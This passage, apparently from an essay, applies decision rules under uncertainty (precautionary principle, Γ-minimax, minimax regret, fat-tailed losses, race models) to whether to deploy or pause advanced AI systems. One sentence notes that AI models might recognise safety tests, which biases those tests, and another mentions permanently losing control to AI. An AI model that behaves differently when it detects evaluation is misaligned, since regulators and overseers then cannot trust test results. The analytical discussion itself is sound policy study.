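| Plan A | Benefit | Extinction | Lesser catastrophe |
| Plan B | Benefit | Lesser catastrophe | Extinction |

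1. Both plans end in catastrophe exactly when the system has a flaw, so they are equally likely to do so. By the precautionary principle, both are acceptable.
2. Plan A attaches extinction to the more likely flaw. Plan B is the same plan with the two catastrophes swapped, which makes extinction less likely. By the covariance condition, only Plan B is acceptable.
3. Plan A is therefore both acceptable and unacceptable, which is a contradiction.

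Appealing to deep uncertainty doesn't rebut the argument, because the two plans fail in the same states and every distribution gives those states the same total probability. Appealing to incommensurability doesn't rebut it either, because the argument compares only the two catastrophes, not a catastrophe with the benefit.

A supporter of precaution could avoid the first theorem by giving up the rule for ties and using severity to choose between plans that are equally likely to end in catastrophe. Stewart acknowledges that some supporters might reject that part of the principle. But they would still face the second theorem. In Stewart's version, even the weaker principle contradicts the claim that, for at least one pair of acts with the same possible outcomes, the sufficiently riskier act is acceptable. For example, each act might lead to catastrophe, a small benefit or a cure for most diseases,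 and the riskier one might make the cure far more likely.

This contradiction nearly restates the two assumptions, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks no benefit could justify a large enough increase in catastrophe risk. But it shows that they have to reject every such exchange, even when the extra risk is modest and the benefit enormous.

### Why the contradiction misses Γ-minimax

Stewart lists Γ-maximin, which is Γ-minimax stated in utilities, among the cautious rules in the spirit of the precautionary principle. But Γ-minimax doesn't satisfy the principle that Peterson and Stewart argue against, because its choices depend on how bad each catastrophe is.

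Suppose extinction has a loss of 990, the lesser catastrophe has a loss of 500 and the benefit is worth 10. Both plans have their highest expected loss when the first flaw has a probability of 3 percent and the second has a probability of 1 percent. That loss is 25.1 for Plan A and 15.3 for Plan B, so Plan B is the Γ-minimax choice, as the covariance condition requires. The same reasoning applies whenever one event is more likely than another under every distribution in a closed set. Moving the worse outcome to the less likely event lowers the expected loss under each distribution, and therefore lowers the highest expected loss.

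Γ-minimax can also favor a plan with a higher probability of catastrophe if its benefit is large enough, which is the kind of exchange the second theorem is about. If the evidence puts the probability of catastrophe from deployment between 0.2 and 0.8 percent, the rule favors deployment for a benefit of 10, even though pausing carries no risk of catastrophe in that example. Peterson's argument therefore doesn't count against a regulator who uses Γ-minimax, though it does count against one who promises always to choose the plan with the lowest probability of catastrophe and to treat ties as equally good.

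### Trade-offs first, caution second

Stewart suggests another way to combine caution with trade-offs, a two-stage rule that goes back to the philosopher Isaac Levi. The decision maker first keeps only the E-admissible options, which are those that are best under at least one distribution in the set, and then applies Γ-maximin to them. In the original deployment example, both actions pass the first stage, and Γ-maximin then selects a pause.

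The two-stage rule can differ from plain Γ-minimax when there is a safe compromise. Suppose the developer in the two-sided example, where deploying an unsafe system loses 100 and pausing a safe one loses 20, could also run the system in isolation, with a loss of 18 either way:

| Option | Worst expected loss | Best under some probability in the range? |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 40 | Yes |
| Pause | 19 | Yes |
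| Run in isolation | 18 | No |

Without lotteries, Γ-minimax chooses isolation. The two-stage rule discards isolation, because at every probability either deploying or pausing is better, and then chooses to pause. Levi's supporters can say that it makes no sense to choose an option that is wrong at every probability. But the developer doesn't know the probability, and isolation has the lowest worst-case expected loss of the three options.

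The two-stage rule's choice between two options can also depend on whether a third is available. If deployment were not an option, isolation would be best whenever the probability was below 10 percent, so it would survive the first stage and beat a pause in the second. Adding deployment changes the choice from isolation to a pause. This violates a requirement that Stewart calls perhaps the most central in the theory of choice, that an acceptable option should stay acceptable when others are removed. Plain Γ-minimax meets the requirement because it scores each option independently of the others. If lotteries are allowed, the two rules agree in this example, since both deploy with probability 1/6.

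Paul Bartha and colleagues propose the opposite order, in which avoiding catastrophe comes first and expected utility decides among the remaining options. This would suit people who think no ordinary benefit can outweigh a catastrophe. In the deployment example, it would favour a pause even if the risk were one in a billion. Stewart notes that others may dislike any strict order, because a very large gain on one criterion seems worth a small sacrifice on the other.

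Lara Buchak doubts that precaution should rest on ambiguity. According to Stewart, Buchak bases it on risk avoidance, giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when their probabilities are known exactly. A regulator who accepted this might pause a system with a known catastrophe risk of 0.9 percent, just below break-even, while a regulator using Γ-minimax would deploy it.

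## Cases where minimax gives poor advice

A regulator can satisfy every axiom behind Γ-minimax and still get bad advice from it, because the advice depends on the probability range and losses that someone supplies.

### A small change at the top of the range

In the original deployment example, the break-even probability is 1 percent. If the range is 0.2 to 0.9 percent, deploying has an expected gain of at least 1, so Γ-minimax recommends deploying. If the upper end rises to 1.1 percent, deploying has an expected loss of up to 1, so the rule recommends pausing. No survey or safety case for an AI catastrophe is precise enough to distinguish 0.9 percent from 1.1 percent.

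Any rule for choosing between two actions has to switch somewhere, and a Bayesian also switches at 1 percent. But a Bayesian near the switch is almost indifferent, so by their own estimate a mistake there does little harm. A Γ-minimax regulator who pauses because the upper end of the range is 1.1 percent avoids an expected loss of at most 1 and may give up an expected gain of 8. The best reply is probably to ask whether anyone can defend an upper end below 1 percent, rather than argue over its exact value. If nobody can, the regulator at least knows that this is the reason for the pause.

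An upper end of 100 percent is worse, because the rule then recommends a pause no matter what else anyone learns. Defenders of precaution usually answer that a catastrophe must be plausible before it counts. Hopster notes that this requirement, sometimes called an "anti-paranoia requirement", excludes doom scenarios that somebody has merely dreamed up. It could also remove extreme distributions from the admissible set. But the requirement would then determine what minimax recommends, because it would set the upper end of the range.

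### When doing nothing is the only minimax policy

Evidence can lose all its influence on a minimax decision even when there is plenty of it. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026), in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, study policymakers such as a central bank that moves an interest rate to bring inflation and unemployment back to target. The bank has only noisy estimates of the two effects, θ₁ and θ₂. If both outcomes are one unit off target and the bank moves its instrument by a, the loss is

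(1 − aθ₁)² + (1 − aθ₂)²

Doing nothing gives a loss of 2. But the two effects might be equal and opposite, in which case the loss is 2 + 2a²θ₁² and any move makes things worse. A policy that responds to noisy data will sometimes move the instrument then. Under mild conditions, the only minimax policy with two or more targets is therefore to ignore the estimates and leave the instrument alone. With at least two targets and two instruments, minimax regret leads to the same policy.

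With one target and one instrument, the minimax choice can be to act if estimates are unbiased, but it is to do nothing if even a tiny bias is possible. Suppose the true effect could be t or −t, and a bias makes the data look the same in both cases. Doing nothing loses 1 in either case, while a move of a loses (1 − ta)² in one and (1 + ta)² in the other. The average of those two losses is 1 + t²a², so the worst-case loss from moving is above 1.

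Safety tests that a model might recognise have this kind of unknown bias, so a strict minimax regulator could end up ignoring them. This doesn't support a pause, because "doing nothing" in these theorems means keeping the status quo, which for many regulators is to let development continue.

Montiel Olea and colleagues don't recommend doing nothing. They prefer an older "cautious rule", which reduces the response when the estimates are noisy. In the example with two targets, if X₁ and X₂ are the estimates and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each, the rule is

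a = (X₁ + X₂) / (X₁² + X₂² + 2σ²)

If both estimates are 1 and σ is 1, the bank moves its instrument by 0.5, half as far as it would if it treated the estimates as exact. If σ is 0.1, it moves by 0.99. The worst expected loss under this rule is 8.7 percent higher than the loss from doing nothing, and with one instrument and unbiased, normally distributed estimates, the excess never exceeds about 10.4 percent. In favourable cases the rule does far better than inaction. That seems a worthwhile trade-off, but possible bias makes the worst case worse, and a regulator can copy the rule only if it has options between full deployment and a pause, such as a staged release when the danger grows with scale.

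### Danger on both sides

Suppose deploying carries a catastrophe risk of 0.1 to 6 percent, while pausing carries a risk of 4 to 5 percent because a less careful rival would take the lead. The catastrophes are equally bad, and nothing else is at stake. Under Γ-minimax, the developer pauses, because the worst-case risk is 5 percent for pausing and 6 percent for deploying. Yet compared with pausing, deploying could lower the risk by as much as 4.9 percentage points and could raise it by at most 2.

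The table shows two ways the risks could be linked. They might rise and fall together if both depend on how hard it is to make any AI system safe, or move in opposite directions if whatever makes the developer's method safe makes the rival's dangerous.

| Link between the risks | Deploying and pausing, best case for deploying | Deploying and pausing, worst case for deploying | Highest regret of deploying | Highest regret of pausing |
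|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move together | 0.1% and 4% | 6% and 5% | 1 point | 3.9 points |
| Move in opposite directions | 0.1% and 5% | 6% and 4% | 2 points | 4.9 points |

A Γ-minimax regulator who must either deploy or pause compares 6 with 5 in both rows, so knowing about the link doesn't affect the choice. A regulator using minimax regret subtracts one risk from the other under each distribution before looking for the worst case. This regulator deploys in both rows or, if allowed to choose by lottery, deploys with a probability of 80 percent in the first row and 71 percent in the second.

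Allowing lotteries also makes this knowledge somewhat useful under Γ-minimax. If the risks move in opposite directions, deploying with a probability of about 14 percent lowers the worst case from 5 to 4.3 percent. If they move together, a lottery doesn't lower the worst case, and the Γ-minimax choice is to pause with certainty.

A supporter of Γ-minimax can reply that the pause keeps the total risk at or below 5 percent, which deployment can't guarantee. The rule also never prefers a pause when deploying is safer under every distribution, because deploying then also has the lower worst case. This defence is reasonable for someone who has promised the public a ceiling on risk, but weak for someone who only wants to avoid catastrophe and has good evidence that the 6 percent figure is far-fetched. Either way, the regulator has to study the dangers of pausing, including the deaths during a delay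 that Bostrom counts, as carefully as those of deploying.

### Costs, miracles and new risks

Sunstein (2024) objects in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that avoiding the worst case in regulation may impose high costs, may give up large benefits or even "miracles", and may create new uncertain risks. Pausing AI would create such a risk if it handed the lead to a careless rival.

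Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to a thousand potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability. It also faces many lesser but still very bad hazards, some of them 90 percent likely. If it follows maximin, it could spend everything it has on the first few catastrophic hazards and have nothing left for the lesser ones that will probably happen.

The lost-benefits example is a technology that might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Wald's maximin rule recommends a ban, because a ban loses nothing. Γ-minimax would recommend a ban only if the evidence allowed a probability of loss above 99.5 percent, the break-even probability for those stakes. The example therefore counts mainly against Wald's rule, as Harsanyi's does.

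Sunstein calls it "bounded uncertainty" when a probability is known only within a band. In his view, most regulatory problems seem to be no worse than this, and cases with no bounds are rare but real. When the uncertainty is bounded, regulators can use breakeven analysis. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it without assigning probabilities. If a technology costs $500 million and brings benefits of $600 million to $500 billion, they should not ban it.

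This method can't settle the deployment example, where the break-even point lies inside the range. It also can't help with the case Sunstein finds hardest, where a technology's harms range from none to human extinction and its benefits from zero to trillions of dollars.

### When maximin makes sense

The philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice Harsanyi attacked, never recommended maximin for every decision. Rawls thought it suited situations with three features:

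- The chooser can't assign probabilities, or is extremely unsure of them.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle in 2006 and added that the threats must be realistic. In his example, someone who knows nothing about the odds should choose an option where they get either $50 or a slap on the wrist over one where they either get $100 or get shot.

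Catastrophic AI clearly has the third feature. It has the first to a large extent, since expert estimates differ by factors of ten or more, though a defensible range is already more knowledge than Rawls assumed. The second feature, that people care little about the gains they give up, is doubtful. Sunstein objects that eliminating the worst cases of AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A person with a fatal illness that AI might help to cure does care about those gains. The second feature is more plausible for a six-month pause than for a permanent ban, and for people who are already rich and healthy than for others.

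The principle may also be trivial. If avoiding a catastrophe means giving up almost nothing, everyone agrees that people should avoid it. In the deployment example, if the benefit fell from 10 to 0.01, pausing would be better at every probability in the range, and nobody would need a worst-case rule. The disputed cases are those in which the gains matter, and in those cases the argument from Rawls does little to support Γ-minimax.

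*There is no core to precaution* goes further and denies that Gardiner's principle, or any other single formula, captures people's intuitions about precaution. Sunstein is more sympathetic. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as a possible case. But he also thinks two of the older examples in this debate, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date, which is a reason to be wary of applying the argument to a new technology.

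### One release or the whole series

Building on work by Johanna Thoma, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that the precautionary principle can give opposite verdicts on AI depending on how many decisions one considers together. In this argument, the principle forbids policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Suppose the threshold is 1 percent and a company plans 50 releases, each with a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe. The principle permits each release but forbids the whole series, which has a 4.9 percent chance of catastrophe. It doesn't specify whether to assess the releases separately or together. Vredenburgh expects politicians to assess them separately, as they have with decisions on climate change.

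Some dangers also build up gradually, and no single release reveals them. Banks can run down their reserves for years with no visible harm, until a shock that the financial system would once have absorbed makes it collapse. If AI systems weaken institutions in this way, a regulator who reviews each release separately will underestimate the risk. Vredenburgh suggests developing something like the stress tests that central banks use.

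Γ-minimax partly avoids the inconsistency because it counts benefits, which also add up over a series. In the example of 50 releases, with a benefit of 10 and a loss of 990 as before, each release has an expected gain of 9, so the rule permits the releases both one at a time and all together, as long as the risks add up.

The rule's decision can also depend on whether systems are assessed separately or together. Suppose the evidence shows that two systems carry a total risk of 1.5 percent but not how the risk divides between them. If a regulator assesses each system separately, the rule pauses both, because either might carry the full 1.5 percent. But the two together have an expected loss of 15 and an expected benefit of 20, so a joint assessment releases both. A regulator can avoid this inconsistency by assessing a company's whole programme, but only if the company discloses that programme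 in advance.

### Losses without limit

With a benefit of 10, raising the loss from 990 to a billion lowers the break-even probability from one in 100 to one in 100 million. If the loss has no limit, the break-even probability is zero, and any positive probability of catastrophe requires a pause. Neither the range nor the choice between Γ-minimax and ordinary Bayesian theory then affects the decision.

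Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that a Bayesian can run into this problem without assuming that any particular outcome is infinitely bad. The result is known as the dismal theorem, and the reasoning has four steps:

1. Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes spread, so an analyst has to estimate the spread from limited data.
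2. Bayes' rule averages over all the spreads that remain possible, including very large ones. The resulting distribution has a fat tail, which means that the probabilities of extreme outcomes shrink more slowly than exponentially.
3. In many standard economic models, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.
4. If welfare falls faster than the probabilities shrink, the expected loss is infinite.

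More ordinary data doesn't solve this problem, because experience contains too little information about events far outside it. Weitzman used 22 climate studies to estimate, very roughly, a 5 percent chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1 percent chance above 20°C.

A simpler version in Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows when the result holds. Let the probability density of a very low consumption level c be proportional to cᵏ, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail, and let γ be relative risk aversion, as in Jones's models. For γ above 1, the expected loss is finite only if

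k + 2 − γ > 0

When k is 1.5 and γ is 2.5, each further halving of consumption adds half as much expected loss as the one before, so the total is finite. When k is 1 and γ is 3.5, each halving adds about 41 percent more than the one before, so the total grows without limit. The conclusion therefore requires both a fat tail and strong risk aversion at consumption levels that nobody has ever observed.

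Nordhaus objects that such a society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were one in 10²⁰. Real societies don't behave like that, so he proposes treating the worst outcome as extremely but not infinitely bad. He also points out that the theorem doesn't include a choice between policies. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they would not affect which policy is best. Likewise, if the expected loss were infinite whether a developer deployed or paused, the theorem would give no reason to pause.

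Weitzman also makes the loss finite, by using a figure similar to the value that governments put on saving a life, and accepts that the answer then depends heavily on that figure. Jones does much the same for AI. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. At that value, deploying AI with a 1 percent risk of death breaks even if a safe deployment is worth about $101,000 per person. With a 5 percent risk, it breaks even at about $526,000. These figures leave out future generations.

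According to Dethier, Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count in decisions. Users of Γ-minimax face the same question when they choose the admissible set. One distribution with infinite expected loss is enough to determine the minimax choice, but a Bayesian who gives that distribution any weight also has infinite expected loss.

### When extinction is not the worst outcome

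A cautious rule protects against whichever outcome its user considers worst, and some people think a long future of suffering would be worse than extinction. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, uses this point to challenge longtermism, the view that securing a long and good future is the most urgent priority.

In Pettigrew's model, a long happy future has a value of 10¹⁹ and a long miserable one −10¹⁹, while extinction within a century is worth almost nothing on that scale. A mediocre future is by far the most likely. The happy future has a probability of one in 100,000, and the miserable one is 100 times less likely. A donor can support a fund that slightly lowers the probability of extinction or one that raises it by the same amount. The first fund clearly has the higher expected value.

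The ranking changes for someone who is moderately risk-averse. Pettigrew uses Buchak's theory, which replaces the probability p of doing at least a certain amount of good with a lower weight, here p to the power 1.5. Someone this risk-averse would be roughly indifferent between 35 units of good for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing. The happy future then gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million and the miserable one about 15 in 100 million. Because the miserable future gets nearly five times the weight of the happy one, despite being 100 times less likely, the theory recommends hastening extinction.

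All the probabilities in this model are precise, so the result comes from risk aversion, not ambiguity. Under Γ-minimax, ambiguity can lead to the same conclusion. If even one distribution in the admissible set makes long-lasting misery more likely than equally intense happiness, survival can have a negative worst-case expected value and so rank below extinction.

Pettigrew doesn't endorse hastening extinction, and expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the values in the model. They could hold that no amount of misery makes it right to end everyone's life, or that killing people is wrong whatever the expected value. Either reply adds a moral constraint that isn't part of any rule for handling probabilities. The argument also doesn't clearly favour deploying AI, because permanently losing control to AI is one way a long, miserable future could come about.

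Pettigrew thinks that someone choosing for a group should give extra weight to its more risk-averse members. For example, if a climber leads a group of eight roped together, and three of them would rather turn back than risk serious injury, Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. This view supports some caution by a regulator, but much less than Γ-minimax requires, because Pettigrew also thinks a government may build nuclear power stations against the wishes of a very cautious minority.

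### Rivals who keep going

Suppose that in the original deployment example a rival will release a copy of the same system if the developer pauses, and the developer will get none of the benefit. Pausing then has a maximum expected loss of 49.5, compared with 40 for deploying, so deploying is the Γ-minimax choice. If the rival might not release the copy, deploying is the Γ-minimax choice only when the chance of release is above 81 percent.

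Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a whole model of a race on this idea. Two players compete for a prize V. The system is safe with probability π, and a failure costs each of them D. The leader pays a cost I to deploy, and the follower receives a share S of the prize. Their expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

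A player's expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether it leads or follows, so that loss doesn't affect which it prefers. If the system is 90 percent likely to be safe, the follower gets none of the prize, and deployment costs 1, then each player wants to deploy first when the prize is worth more than 1.1. But if a catastrophe causes a loss of 100, deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize is worth more than 12.2. If the loss is 1,000, the prize has to be worth more than 112. Tan calls the gap between the threshold for wanting to deploy first and the threshold for positive expected value the "suicide region", and a worse catastrophe makes it wider.

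The result is even stronger if a player trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If it thinks its own system is 90 percent likely to be safe and the rival's only 80 percent, then with a catastrophe counted as a loss of 100, it would deploy even for a prize of zero. This is sensible if the belief is true, since going first halves the risk, but disastrous if each player believes this about its own system and neither takes the time to make its system safer.

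Tan suggests making developers liable for harm and sharing the prize. If the follower received 45 percent of the prize, the smallest prize that triggers deployment would rise from 1.1 to 11. Tan expects the threat of liability to deter unsafe deployment even though nobody could enforce it after an extinction, because the same flaws can also cause disasters that people survive.

The cancellation depends on the assumptions that the rival will deploy if the player waits and that waiting does not make the rival's system safer. Tan contrasts this with a model by RAND researchers in which players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint can be stable if a catastrophe would do enough harm.

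The number of competitors matters too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect that reaching their goal will do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026) explains that a catastrophe would affect each firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. But if a firm commits to going slower and its rivals believe it, they may slow down as well, so a pause by one developer could reduce the total risk in this model.

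Roussel and colleagues find that self-interest can justify a pause in more cases. They model two states that either race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if they win, or pause to make their systems as safe as possible. The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states and shows how large the loss from a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, for pausing to be the better choice.

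| Assumptions | If the rival also pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty about building superintelligence | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two figures in a row, each state should do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. In the deployment example, a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as a safe deployment is good, so each state should pause even if the other races.

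This differs from Tan's result because a state that pauses can still win. In the first row, a state that pauses has an 18 percent chance of beating a racing rival, and its own system would be safe, so pausing lowers the total risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent. As that chance of winning approaches zero, so does the reduction in risk, and the harm a catastrophe would have to cause to justify pausing rises without limit.
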